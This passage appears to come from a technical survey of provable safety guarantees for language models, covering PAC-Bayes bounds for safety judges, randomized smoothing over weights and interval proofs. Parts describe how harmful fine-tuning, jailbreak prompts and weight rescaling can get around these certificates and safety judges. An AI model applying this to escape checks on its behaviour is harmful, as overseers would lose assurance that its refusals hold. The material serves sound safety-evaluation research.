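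Their bound did apply to a neighborhood of the weights, since it limited the average error of a network with fresh noise added to its weights. But it covered only a simplified version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2019) reports that they could not scale it to larger problems.

Later researchers obtained bounds for larger models by replacing noise with compression. A bound for one fixed model requires a posterior with all its probability on a single point. A Gaussian prior gives every single point a probability of zero, so the divergence would be infinite. The researchers avoided this by rounding the model to finite precision and using a prior over computer files, in which a file of C bits has a probability of about 2 to the power −C. The divergence is then about C × ln 2, or 0.69C nats. A model that compresses well therefore has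 a small divergence, however many weights it has. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues used this approach for large image classifiers in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2019).

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. To keep the files short, they trained models from scratch with SubLoRA, a method in which a short list of trained numbers determines the changes to a much larger set of weights. They counted each document as one example because the tokens within a document depend on one another. The bounds were non-vacuous for models with over 800 million weights, but the model with the best bound wrote ungrammatical text.

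In the follow-up *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents as data points, using a theorem that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. A dataset has far more tokens than documents, so they could use much larger files. They took public LLaMA2 models that others had rounded to 2 bits per weight and computed bounds on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The error here is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is wrong.

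| Model, rounded to 2 bits | Upper bound on next-token error |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 99.99% |

The largest model has the worst bound mainly because its file is so long. At 2 bits per weight, 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits, or about 97 billion nats. Dividing by twice the number of tokens and taking the square root gives a gap of about 20 percentage points. The same calculation gives about 6 points for the 7-billion-weight model, so the larger model probably predicted the data slightly better.

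The token-level bound covers new continuations of contexts already in the dataset but, unlike document-level bounds, does not cover new contexts. A next-token error rate also reveals little about whether a model refuses harmful requests.

These bounds cover only the compressed model and include no weight noise, so they no longer describe a neighborhood. The bound for the 2-bit copy of LLaMA2-70B doesn't apply to the original, even though the two are close in weight space. This could matter because Kaya found that even 4-bit rounding changed one chat model's compliance with jailbreaks by about 10 points. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to models trained by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. It encodes only the change from the pre-trained weights, which makes the file shorter, but the bound still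 covers only one compressed update.

### An attempt to leave the model unmodified

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, tried to bound the error of a trained network without adding noise or compressing it. Their method, which is not PAC-Bayes, divides the space of possible inputs into 200 regions and counts how many training examples land in each. The bound is the training error plus a margin computed from those counts.

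They applied it to 30 public image classifiers with up to 645 million weights, evaluated on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. The bounds ranged from 30 to 56 percent, depending on the network and how they drew the regions. The networks' actual test errors were between 12 and 30 percent.

For a given set of regions, the formula adds the same margin to every network's training error. With the simplest regions the margin is 36.7 points, which gives a bound of 40.1 percent for a vision transformer with a training error of 3.5 percent and 42.2 percent for a RegNet with a training error of 5.6 percent. On new images, however, the RegNet had a much lower error than the transformer, 11.8 percent against 20.3 percent.

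More seriously, the fixed margin means the theorem cannot be true as stated. Than and Phan state that it holds for any model, including one that depends on the training data. One such model is a lookup table that stores the right label for every training image and gives a wrong label to every other image. Its training error is zero and its error on new images is close to 100 percent, yet with the best regions the formula would cap that error at about 26.5 percent. The bounds did exceed the test errors of all 30 networks, but adding 26 points or more to a well-trained classifier's training error would usually exceed its test error anyway.

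### Certificates for safety judges

A safety judge is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe, often so that a developer can block another model's harmful answers. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, November 2026) gives compression bounds on the error rates of such judges. Each bound, called a certificate in the paper, holds with high probability for a single model and is not a worst-case guarantee over a region of weights.

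They fine-tuned five judges: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. With ordinary LoRA, every bound was vacuous. On BeaverTails, the largest of their four datasets, the LoRA files took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. With 300,567 examples, even the smallest file allows a gap of about 0.96.

Lamb and colleagues therefore developed LoRA-GT, which trains only one, two or four numbers per layer. Fixed random matrices, which a program can regenerate from a stored seed, turn those numbers into changes to the layer's weights. After training, the method rounds each number to a few bits, using one scale for all the layers. In the larger Llama Guard model, the smallest version needs 64 bits for the trained numbers and 16 for the scale. The base model adds no bits to this total because its developers fixed it before anyone drew the sample.

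Those 80 bits cost about 55 nats, a ten-thousandth of the cost of the Alpaca update. In McAllester's formula, this gives a gap of about 0.20 with just 792 examples. (The full file is slightly longer because it also records the seed and the chosen settings. Lamb and colleagues partly make up for this by using a tighter bound.)

The table shows the ranges across the five judges. The bounds hold with 95 percent confidence.

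| Dataset | Examples | Upper bound on error, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails, the bounds are within about 2 points of the test errors. But the judges with useful bounds make more mistakes than the ordinary LoRA judges. On Egida, the smallest Qwen judge got 16.8 percent of the test cases wrong with LoRA-GT and 8.7 percent with ordinary LoRA, which has a vacuous bound.

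A developer can also get a guarantee for that judge by holding some labeled examples out of training and testing the finished judge on them. The resulting bound doesn't depend on the length of the file. Lamb and colleagues compared the two methods. With very little held-out data, PAC-Bayes was better by up to 27 points on Egida. Held-out testing did better once they reserved about 10 percent of Egida or OpenAI Moderation, or about 1 percent of Aegis. On BeaverTails, the methods stayed within 3 points of each other. The case for PAC-Bayes is therefore strongest when labeled data is too scarce to set any aside.

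Lamb and colleagues put all the posterior's probability on the finished judge because developers deploy one fixed judge, and a noisy posterior would require them to sample and run many copies. They acknowledge that a noisy posterior might give tighter bounds. But a certificate for a single point doesn't cover the judge after someone rounds or fine-tunes its weights again. If the changed judge's file is still short, the developer can compute a new bound by running that judge once over the labeled data.

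The certificate also depends on where the text came from. The answers in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B and those in Aegis from Mistral-7B-v0.1, both models from 2023. Egida mixes answers from ten models, so its bound applies to the mixture but not to any one model. A developer who changes the monitored model, its system prompt or the kind of request it receives needs a new labeled sample.

Finally, the error rate counts false alarms and missed harms equally. If 10 percent of the texts were harmful, a judge that called everything safe would have an error rate of 10 percent, lower than any bound in the table.

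### Bounds that keep the Gaussian noise

Two papers from May 2026 keep Gaussian noise in the bound, so their results still concern neighborhoods. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* studies tiny transformers that learn functions of binary strings. The researchers hand-design a transformer that computes the target function and calculate the length of its weight vector and the sharpness of its loss. They assume that the trained network is no worse on either measure.

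The PAC-Bayes bound on the average error under noise of scale σ has two parts. The first is roughly σ² times the sharpness, because more noise increases the error. The second comes from the divergence and grows with the length of the weight vector divided by σ, because the chosen weights must be specified more precisely when there is less noise. The σ that gives the tightest bound balances the two parts.

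For one class of functions of 20 bits, the fully proved version of the bound needs about 2 billion examples to become non-vacuous. There are only about 1.05 million different 20-bit strings, so a learner could see every possible input many times before then. A second version replaces the loosest part of the proof with measurements and is non-vacuous with 8,192 examples. But those measurements come from the worst of ten random functions, which gives an estimate, not a proved limit. The assumption about the trained network is also unproved, although the trained networks had shorter weight vectors and lower sharpness than the hand-built ones, by about two orders of magnitude.

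*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports non-vacuous Gaussian bounds on a far larger scale, for LoRA adapters on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The gap in its bounds grows with √(q/N), where q is the number of trained weights in the adapter and N is the amount of data. Even a minimal adapter, with rank 1 on two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers, has 524,288 trained weights. With 52,000 examples, the square root is 3.2, so the bound can be useful only if the constant multiplying it is small or if N counts tokens instead of examples. The paper describes all its token-level bounds as non-vacuous. If they are correct, they are an exception to the rule that bounds for large models rest on compression. The neighborhood would still be limited, because the noise affects only the adapter and not the billions of weights in the base model.

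### What a safety evaluator can use

A safety evaluator can usually bound a neighborhood average more easily without PAC-Bayes. If the test prompts were not used in training, the evaluator can treat the Gaussian cloud as fixed. The bound then needs no divergence term, so it holds however far training moved the weights. With 1,000 fresh prompts, each answered by a newly sampled noisy copy of the model, the average failure rate over the cloud is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured rate, with 95 percent confidence. PAC-Bayes is useful when the only labeled prompts are the ones the developer trained on.

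Neither method can rule out rare failures. With 52,000 examples, no observed errors and a divergence of zero, the tighter form of the bound that Madras and colleagues use still allows an error rate of about 1 in 2,900. A model that gave dangerous instructions on one prompt in 100,000 could easily pass such a test. Averages also don't show how failures are distributed. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a fine-tuned model can meet a limit on average safety loss and still get worse on a substantial share of safety prompts. An average over both prompts and weights can also hide a few noisy copies of the model that fail on most prompts.

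The guarantee also holds only if future prompts come from the same source as the sample. That source can include jailbreak prompts, as Egida does. But attackers who study a model and write new prompts against it change the source, so the bound does not apply to those prompts.

Like any test that uses random noise, a PAC-Bayes bound can miss a fault at deliberately chosen weights, because even a perfect average score is compatible with a fault close to θ along a single direction. The theorem holds for every posterior at once, including one centered on weights that an attacker has fine-tuned, but this gives no protection against the attacker, because the bound for that posterior starts from the error rate of the attacker's own model. If that model and its noisy copies comply with 90 percent of the harmful requests in the sample, the upper bound on their failure rate will be above 90 percent.

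## Randomized smoothing over weights

A PAC-Bayes bound extends a model's test results to new prompts but doesn't protect against someone who changes the weights. Randomized smoothing keeps the prompts fixed and gives a worst-case guarantee for every weight setting within some distance of θ, including one that an attacker picks. The guarantee applies to a smoothed model, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to its weights before each answer, so the guaranteed score is an average over a neighborhood of weights.

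### Smoothing an image classifier

Researchers developed randomized smoothing to protect image classifiers against attackers who alter a picture slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presented the version that others later adapted to weights. Its smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of scale σ to many copies of a picture, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label.

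Suppose there are only two labels, and the ordinary classifier gives the right one on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the right label for every altered picture within a distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Since Φ(1.28) is about 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, no change shorter than 0.32 can flip the label.

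The theorem holds for any classifier, so it applies to networks of any size. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier labeled 67 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, and for 49 percent of pictures its label was provably correct after any change shorter than 0.5. Guarantees for longer changes required more noise, which made the classifier less accurate. With enough noise to cover changes of up to 3, it was provably correct on 12 percent of pictures, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 44 percent.

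A small radius is useful for images because an attacker who wants changes to an image to go unnoticed has to keep them small. Someone who fine-tunes a model doesn't have this reason to stay close to the original weights.

### Why averaging limits how fast a score can change

A model with one weight w might refuse every harmful request when w is below 0 and none when w is above 0. Its safety score would then drop from 1 to 0 at a single point. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.003 to w and averaging the score over the noisy copies makes the drop gradual. The average is 0.5 at w = 0, because half the copies land on each side, and it is still 0.37 at w = 0.001.

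The same argument works for any number of weights and any network, however erratic:

1. The smoothed score at θ is a weighted average of the ordinary scores of all weight settings. The Gaussian cloud around θ supplies the weighting.
2. An update of length r moves the center of the cloud. It does not change the score of any weight setting, only how much each one counts.
3. In every direction perpendicular to the update, the old and new clouds are identical. Along the update, they are two bell curves whose centers are r/σ standard deviations apart.
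4. If the old average was p, the failures had a total share of 1 − p in the old cloud. They do the most harm if they all lie as far as possible in the direction of the update, beyond a flat boundary Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the old center.
5. The new center is r/σ standard deviations closer to that boundary, so the share of the new cloud on the safe side is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

No other arrangement of failures gives a lower average. Cohen and colleagues proved that guaranteeing a larger radius requires knowing more about the classifier than p, because a classifier with exactly this flat boundary would fail just beyond the current radius.

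### From images to weights

Chen and colleagues applied this to the weights of language models. Let p now be the smoothed model's average score on a benchmark before fine-tuning, and let r be the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. Their first theorem, which they credit to Salman and colleagues (2019), is

new score ≥ p − r/(√(2π)σ).

The smoothed score can never change faster than about 0.4/σ per unit of distance, which is the height of the bell curve at its peak. The second theorem is the result of the five steps above:

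new score ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

It gives a tighter bound because a score near 1 starts on the flat part of the curve and falls slowly at first. Both theorems bound the score of the fine-tuned model with noise added to its weights.

Smoothing over weights predates its use on language models, which Chen and colleagues present as their contribution. *CRFL* (2021) used it to certify robustness against backdoors planted by some of the many parties jointly training a model. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) used a similar bound to certify a limit on how much a model could learn from a protected dataset, provided its weights stayed within a stated distance of a reference model's.

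The closest precedent is a watermark, a hidden behavior that lets a model's owner recognize a stolen copy. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) trained an 18-layer image classifier to give a fixed label to pictures with certain text on them. To check a suspected copy, the owner adds noise to its weights many times and takes the median accuracy on those pictures. With noise of standard deviation σ = 1, they could guarantee that this median would stay at or above 51 percent after any change to the weights of length 1. The watermark lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3 to 86.0 percent.

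Fine-tuning at a low learning rate moved the weights by 2.85 in the first pass over the data, so the thief would leave the certified region about a third of the way through that pass. But the smoothed watermark was still at 100 percent after 50 passes, while the same fine-tuned classifier without noise recognized only 9.4 percent of the trigger pictures. A smoothed score can therefore stay perfect while the behavior almost vanishes from the model without noise. This matters little for a watermark, since the owner controls the test and can add the noise, but a safety evaluator usually cares about the model without noise.

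### A certificate for Qwen2.5-7B

Chen and colleagues' main example is Qwen2.5-7B's refusal on AdvBench, with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. The table shows the score each theorem guarantees after an update of length r.

| Distance r | First theorem | Second theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.00384 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | none | 0.02 |

For an image classifier, only a majority of noisy copies must agree, so the usual radius ends where the guarantee falls to one half, here at about 0.0038. A developer would probably want a guarantee that the model refuses more than half of all harmful requests. Keeping the guaranteed score at 0.8 limits the distance to 0.0013.

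These numbers depend on which of the paper's conflicting noise scales is right. With p still at 0.9, the second theorem gives:

| Noise scale σ | Distance at which the guarantee is 0.5 | Guaranteed score at 0.01 | Guaranteed score at 0.071 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.0038 | 0.02 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.61 | practically 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.038 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The last column uses the length of the shortest fine-tuning update that Chen and colleagues measured. Even the most generous reading of σ gives no useful guarantee at that distance.

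### How far real updates move the weights

Chen and colleagues list seven distances between pairs of models and a "guaranteed region" of radius 0.01. They compare these distances with 251, the length of the noise vector at σ = 0.003, which they treat as the size of the basin.

| Pair of models | Distance | Multiple of 0.01 | Shorter than the noise (251)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after harmful fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 | 7 | yes |
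| Before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 | 25 | yes |
| Before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 314 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its base version | 25.98 | 2,598 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its official long-context version | 152.06 | 15,206 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version distilled by DeepSeek | 358.99 | 35,899 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,820.83 | 182,083 | no |

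The paper acknowledges that all seven distances are outside the guaranteed region. At a distance of 0.071, the score that the second theorem guarantees with σ = 0.003 is less than 1 in 10¹¹⁰.

Chen and colleagues also state that common fine-tuning always stays inside the basin, but two of their entries are longer than 251. They explain that the largest is the distance between two separately trained models, included for reference. They do not explain the other, which is for the DeepSeek model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also do not appear to have measured the Math model's basin separately, so 251 may not apply to it.

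Comparing lengths is a poor test of whether a model is inside the basin, because training does not move the weights in a random direction. The test would count both the harmfully fine-tuned model and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which is only 26 away and has had no alignment training, as inside.

Even a change of number format can exceed the certified radius. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights with a typical size of 0.02. Converting them from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changes each weight by about 0.00003. The combined change has a length of about 2.6, nearly 700 times the certified radius of 0.0038.

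### The limit set by the number of weights

The gap between 0.0038 and 251 follows from a simple ratio. In k dimensions, noise of scale σ has a length of about σ√k, while the radius at which the guarantee reaches one half is σΦ⁻¹(p). Dividing one by the other gives

certified radius / noise length = Φ⁻¹(p)/√k.

The ratio of the certified radius to the noise length does not depend on the noise scale. With 7 billion weights and p = 0.9, it is about 0.000015. To certify a radius of a tenth of the noise length, the noise must be limited to k dimensions, where k is at most (1.28/0.1)², or about 164. If the guaranteed score has to be 0.8 instead of 0.5, k can be at most 19.

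A higher p helps only a little, as the next table shows. The last column gives the number of answers an evaluator would need to collect, with no failures, to establish p with 99.9 percent confidence.

| Average score p | Certified radius for σ = 0.003 | Largest k for a tenth of the noise length | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0038 | 164 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 0.0070 | 541 | 688 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0112 | 1,383 | about 69,000 |
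| 0.999999 | 0.0143 | 2,259 | about 6.9 million |

Reducing the failure rate from one in ten to one in a million less than quadruples the radius. A radius of 0.071 would require a failure rate below 1 in 10¹²³, which no feasible amount of sampling could establish. Chen and colleagues point out that a smoothed model with p = 1 would never forget anything. But with Gaussian noise, p = 1 would require practically every possible model of that architecture to pass the test.

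A different kind of noise would not remove the limit either. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a theorem by Wu and colleagues (2021) that applies to any continuous noise distribution symmetric about zero. Under this theorem, the certified radius is less than 5/√k times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a share p of the noise. For a ball of radius 251 and k = 7 billion weights, the certified radius is at most 0.015. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) mentions one proposed way around the problem, double-sampling randomized smoothing, which samples from a second noise distribution to gather more information.

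Boxes are even harder to certify. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for a wide class of noise distributions, the largest box that smoothing can certify shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. With Gaussian noise, the corners of the box must fit inside the certified ball. For Qwen2.5-7B, a ball of radius 0.0038 holds a box with a half-width of about 0.00000005. If a 4-bit format spreads its sixteen values evenly from −0.05 to 0.05, rounding can move a weight more than 70,000 times as far as this box allows. Interval methods, which track a range of possible values through the network, handle boxes without noise.

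The certified radius is proportional to the noise scale σ, so training a model to tolerate more noise can enlarge the radius. The small GPT-2 model that Chen and colleagues trained under noise tolerated σ = 0.035 fairly well. If a safety score averaged 0.9 at that scale, the certified radius would be 0.045, about a twelfth of the shortest fine-tuning distance in the same experiment.

Chen and colleagues expect larger models to close the gap eventually, because their basins are wider and, in theory, they need smaller updates to learn a new task. They use "randomized smoothing regime" for the range of distances that would be both safe and long enough for learning, and acknowledge that current models are not fully in it. If σ kept doubling as it did between 7 and 32 billion weights, and harmful fine-tuning still moved the weights by 0.071, a model would need roughly 4 trillion weights before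 the certified radius reached that distance. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from only two model sizes and the fine-tuning distance could shrink or grow with scale.

### Could a small adapter be certified?

Since the ratio depends on k, a developer could leave most of the weights fixed and let users train only a few numbers. A recent method makes this realistic. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which changes each weight matrix W to

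W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W, the P matrices are random, and all of them stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₖ, which every layer can share. With 13 such numbers, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent. With 120, the score reached 95 percent.

At p = 0.9, the certified radius is 36 percent of the noise length for an adapter with 13 numbers and 12 percent for one with 120. Even smaller adapters can be useful. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tuned ten models using between one and eight numbers. They chose the values without gradients, by trying settings and fitting a statistical model to the scores. With four numbers or fewer, this method matched or beat reinforcement learning on most of the math benchmarks they used for the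 comparison.

Kulkarni and colleagues searched within a box, and the way they chose its size suggests how a certificate might work. Adam, a standard optimizer, moves each number by at most about the learning rate η in one step, so after S steps no number has moved much more than b = ηS. For four numbers, the corners of a box with half-width b are 2b from its center. Certifying the whole box at p = 0.9 therefore requires σ of at least 1.56b. The model would have to refuse 90 percent of harmful requests, on average, even under noise that often moves it outside the box.

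A company that hosts a model and sells fine-tuning could use such a certificate. It could keep the base weights private, reject any adapter outside the certified range, and add the noise itself. With only one customer, it would be easier to test the fine-tuned model directly, but with many thousands of adapters, one certificate could replace many tests. Nobody appears to have published a certificate for refusals, and both groups' experiments were about mathematics.

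A small number of trainable weights does not make an adapter harmless. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) increased refusals by adding

α × ŝ × w̄ᵀ

to a weight matrix. Here ŝ is a direction in the model's activations linked to refusal, w̄ is the average row of the matrix, and the number α sets the strength. Earlier work had removed such a direction from the weights. An adapter with a single trainable number could therefore be dangerous if that number controlled the refusal direction, and the smoothed score would have to reflect that.

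TinyLoRA also limits what customers can teach a model. When Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters on worked solutions instead of rewards, accuracy reached only 83 percent. A company whose customers want the model to imitate a writing style or learn the contents of a set of documents would probably need to train far more weights than smoothing can usefully cover.

### What the guarantee covers and what it costs

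The certificate covers the noisy model, so someone who downloads the weights can avoid it by not adding noise. The theorems do not bound the score at any single weight setting, including the fine-tuned weights.

If the model draws new noise for each answer, its long-run share of acceptable answers on the test prompts equals the smoothed score. Chen and colleagues suggest that one fixed noisy copy is enough in practice, and they give a theorem that limits how far its score can fall below the average. But the theorem assumes a limit on how fast the unsmoothed score changes with the weights, and a score built from yes-or-no judgments has no such limit because it jumps between values. A single copy could therefore do much worse than the average, and the paper's only evidence that it won't is practical experience.

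The prompts are also fixed, so a guarantee for AdvBench does not extend to jailbreaks, even if the weights never change. Chen and colleagues offer a heuristic extension that treats a swapped token as a small change to the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the swapped tokens' vectors could differ by a total of only 0.0038 before the guarantee fell to one half. They give examples of tokens that are close together, such as "hi" with and without a space before it, but acknowledge that most substitutions make a larger difference.

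Computation is a smaller obstacle than the radius. For a model with 7 billion weights, the 100,000 samples that Chen and colleagues used would require 700 trillion random numbers. Establishing p = 0.9 takes far fewer samples. If 930 of 1,000 sampled answers were acceptable, an evaluator could conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that the average is above 0.9. One certificate also covers the whole set of prompts, whereas Cohen and colleagues needed a new one for each picture, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) cut the computation per picture nearly tenfold by replacing most of the sampling with a calculation on the classifier's output probabilities. A similar saving for weights would reduce the computation each certificate needs but would not enlarge the certified region.

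### Is a certified model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. They mainly argue, about image classifiers, that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of answer and does not show that the current answer is right. A classifier can have a certificate for a wrong label, including one that an attacker caused.

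The same holds for weights. The theorem also limits how fast a score can rise, so a model that complies with nearly every harmful request is certified just as firmly to keep doing so after small updates. This objection is weaker for a safety score, though, because a safety evaluator has judged the model's answers and knows whether p is high, whereas a user who receives an unfamiliar picture does not know its true label.

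Cullen and colleagues also warn that the word "guarantee" may lead people to drop other protections, although each certificate covers only one kind of attack. A certificate over weights covers only changes up to a certain length, and length is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. At the learning rate of the harmful AdvBench run, 0.000001, a full-sized Adam step on 7 billion weights has a length of about 0.084, so the attacker could leave the certified region in one step.

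An attacker can also rescale a model's weights so that it gives the same answers but a smaller change to the weights will break it. Halving the output of the two-weight network b × max(0, ax) requires moving the weights by at least 0.41 when a = b = 1, but only about 0.05 when a = 10 and b = 0.1. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) use such rewritings against a different kind of certificate, one based on how much harmful information a model contains. They construct a model that contains none by two standard measures but still recovers the harmful ability in one gradient step. They conclude that a certificate of tamper resistance has to constrain how an attack proceeds as well as what the model contains at release. A smoothing certificate limits the damage at each distance, but not how quickly an attacker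 can cover that distance.

Chen and colleagues answer the concern about small radii by pointing out that the guarantee allows for the worst direction, which ordinary fine-tuning rarely follows. A typical update should therefore move the weights much farther before it does harm. The watermark's survival through 50 passes of fine-tuning supports this. But the reply depends on how fine-tuning usually behaves, which the theorem does not cover, and it cannot apply to attackers.

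The harmful run also suggests a limit on how much a better method could enlarge the radius. If its ten training steps made the model comply, no method could certify a high refusal rate for the plain model out to a distance of 0.071. That distance is about 18 times the smoothing radius of 0.0038, so a better method might enlarge the radius by up to that factor. Both Alpaca runs would still end outside the larger radius.

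## Proving that every point in a box of weights is safe

Interval methods can prove that a model behaves acceptably at every weight setting in a box. The proof applies to the model without added noise. An early use was for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of one fixed value. Running such a network involves drawing a value for every weight. If the distributions are Gaussian and centered on θ, this is the same as picking a random neighbor of θ from a Gaussian cloud.

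### Safe boxes inside a cloud of weights

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, looked for a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn this way is safe. They call a network safe if its output stays within set limits for every input in a given region, such as all slightly altered versions of one picture. Their method has three steps:

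1. Draw a weight setting at random and put a box around it.
2. Try to prove that every setting in the box is safe, and discard the box if the proof fails.
3. After many draws, remove any overlap between the remaining boxes and add up their probabilities.

If the proved boxes contain 60 percent of the cloud, at least 60 percent of the networks drawn from it are safe. This bound is certain, unlike one from random testing.

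A proof that a box is safe may cover very little of the cloud when there are many weights. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) gives the example of an interval reaching three standard deviations to each side of the mean, which contains 99.7 percent of draws for a single weight. A box of that width in 1,000 weights contains only about 7 percent. With 7 billion weights, a box would have to reach about 6.5 standard deviations to each side to contain half of the cloud, and its corners would then be about 6.5 times as far from the center as a typical random neighbor.

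Batten and colleagues also found a mistake in the program behind the 2020 results. The probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its intervals, so the program should have calculated this product for each box and then added the results. Instead, it added the interval probabilities for each weight across all the boxes and then multiplied the sums. Suppose there are two weights, and one safe box covers the lower half of both distributions while another covers the upper half of both. Each box has a probability of 0.25, so the total should be 0.5. The program's method gives (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, which counts the two untested quarters as safe.

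The 2020 paper reported useful bounds for networks with over a million weights. With the program corrected, the average bound on MNIST handwritten digits was 72.0 percent for a network with about 270,000 weights and 0.0 percent for one with about 1.9 million. The larger network also had a poor accuracy of 68 percent. Batten and colleagues' own method, which enlarges each box until the proof fails, raised the bound for a network with about 100,000 weights from 26.0 to 58.4 percent, but the bound for the largest network stayed at zero.

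Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, added upper bounds. They also obtained useful certificates for a 471,000-weight network that distinguishes two kinds of traffic sign, after training it to resist altered images.

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) extended safe boxes to controllers that run indefinitely. They looked for a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave while the weights stay in the box. If such a set exists, the system stays safe forever, even if the controller draws new weights from the box at every step. They trained a neural network to propose the set, used a solver to search for counterexamples, and retrained the network on each one until the solver proved that none remained.

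For a simplified pendulum that the controller must keep upright, the safety proof covered a box reaching 2 standard deviations to each side when the first layer was fixed, and 1.5 when every layer could vary. The controller can then reject any draw of weights outside the box.

### Carrying ranges through a network

The usual tool for such proofs is interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network's calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. Consider a network that computes a refusal score from one input x,

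score = v₁ max(0, w₁x) + v₂ max(0, w₂x),

and refuses when the score is positive. Let x = 1, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1, so that the score is 1. Now allow each of the four weights to move by up to 0.1.

1. In the first layer, w₁x lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and w₂x lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Both ranges are positive, so max(0, ·) leaves them unchanged.
2. Multiplying the first range by v₁, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, gives 1.71 to 2.31. Multiplying the second by v₂, which lies between −1.1 and −0.9, gives −1.21 to −0.81.
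3. Adding the two lower ends gives 0.50, and adding the two upper ends gives 1.50.

The score is therefore positive everywhere in the box, so the network refuses this input at every weight setting in it. For a box of half-width b, the lower end of the score's range is 1 − 5b, so the proof works for any b below 0.2. The calculation covers infinitely many weight settings and takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally.

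In this small network the range is exact, because some setting of the weights in the box produces each end of it. In larger networks, the ranges soon become too wide to be useful. Rounding to 4 bits, for example, might move a weight by about 0.003. If a neuron has 4,096 inputs of size 1 and every weight moves that far in the worst direction, the neuron's value changes by 4,096 × 0.003, or 12.3. Random noise with σ = 0.003 would typically change it by only 0.003 × √4,096, or 0.19, because most of the changes cancel.

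The gap widens at the next layer. Suppose that layer also has 4,096 inputs of about size 1, each now uncertain by ±12.3, and weights of about 0.02 that can each move by 0.003. The proved range for one of its neurons is about ±1,170, while random noise in both layers would typically shift the value by about 0.31. The ratio of the proved range to the typical shift has grown from 64 to nearly 3,800.

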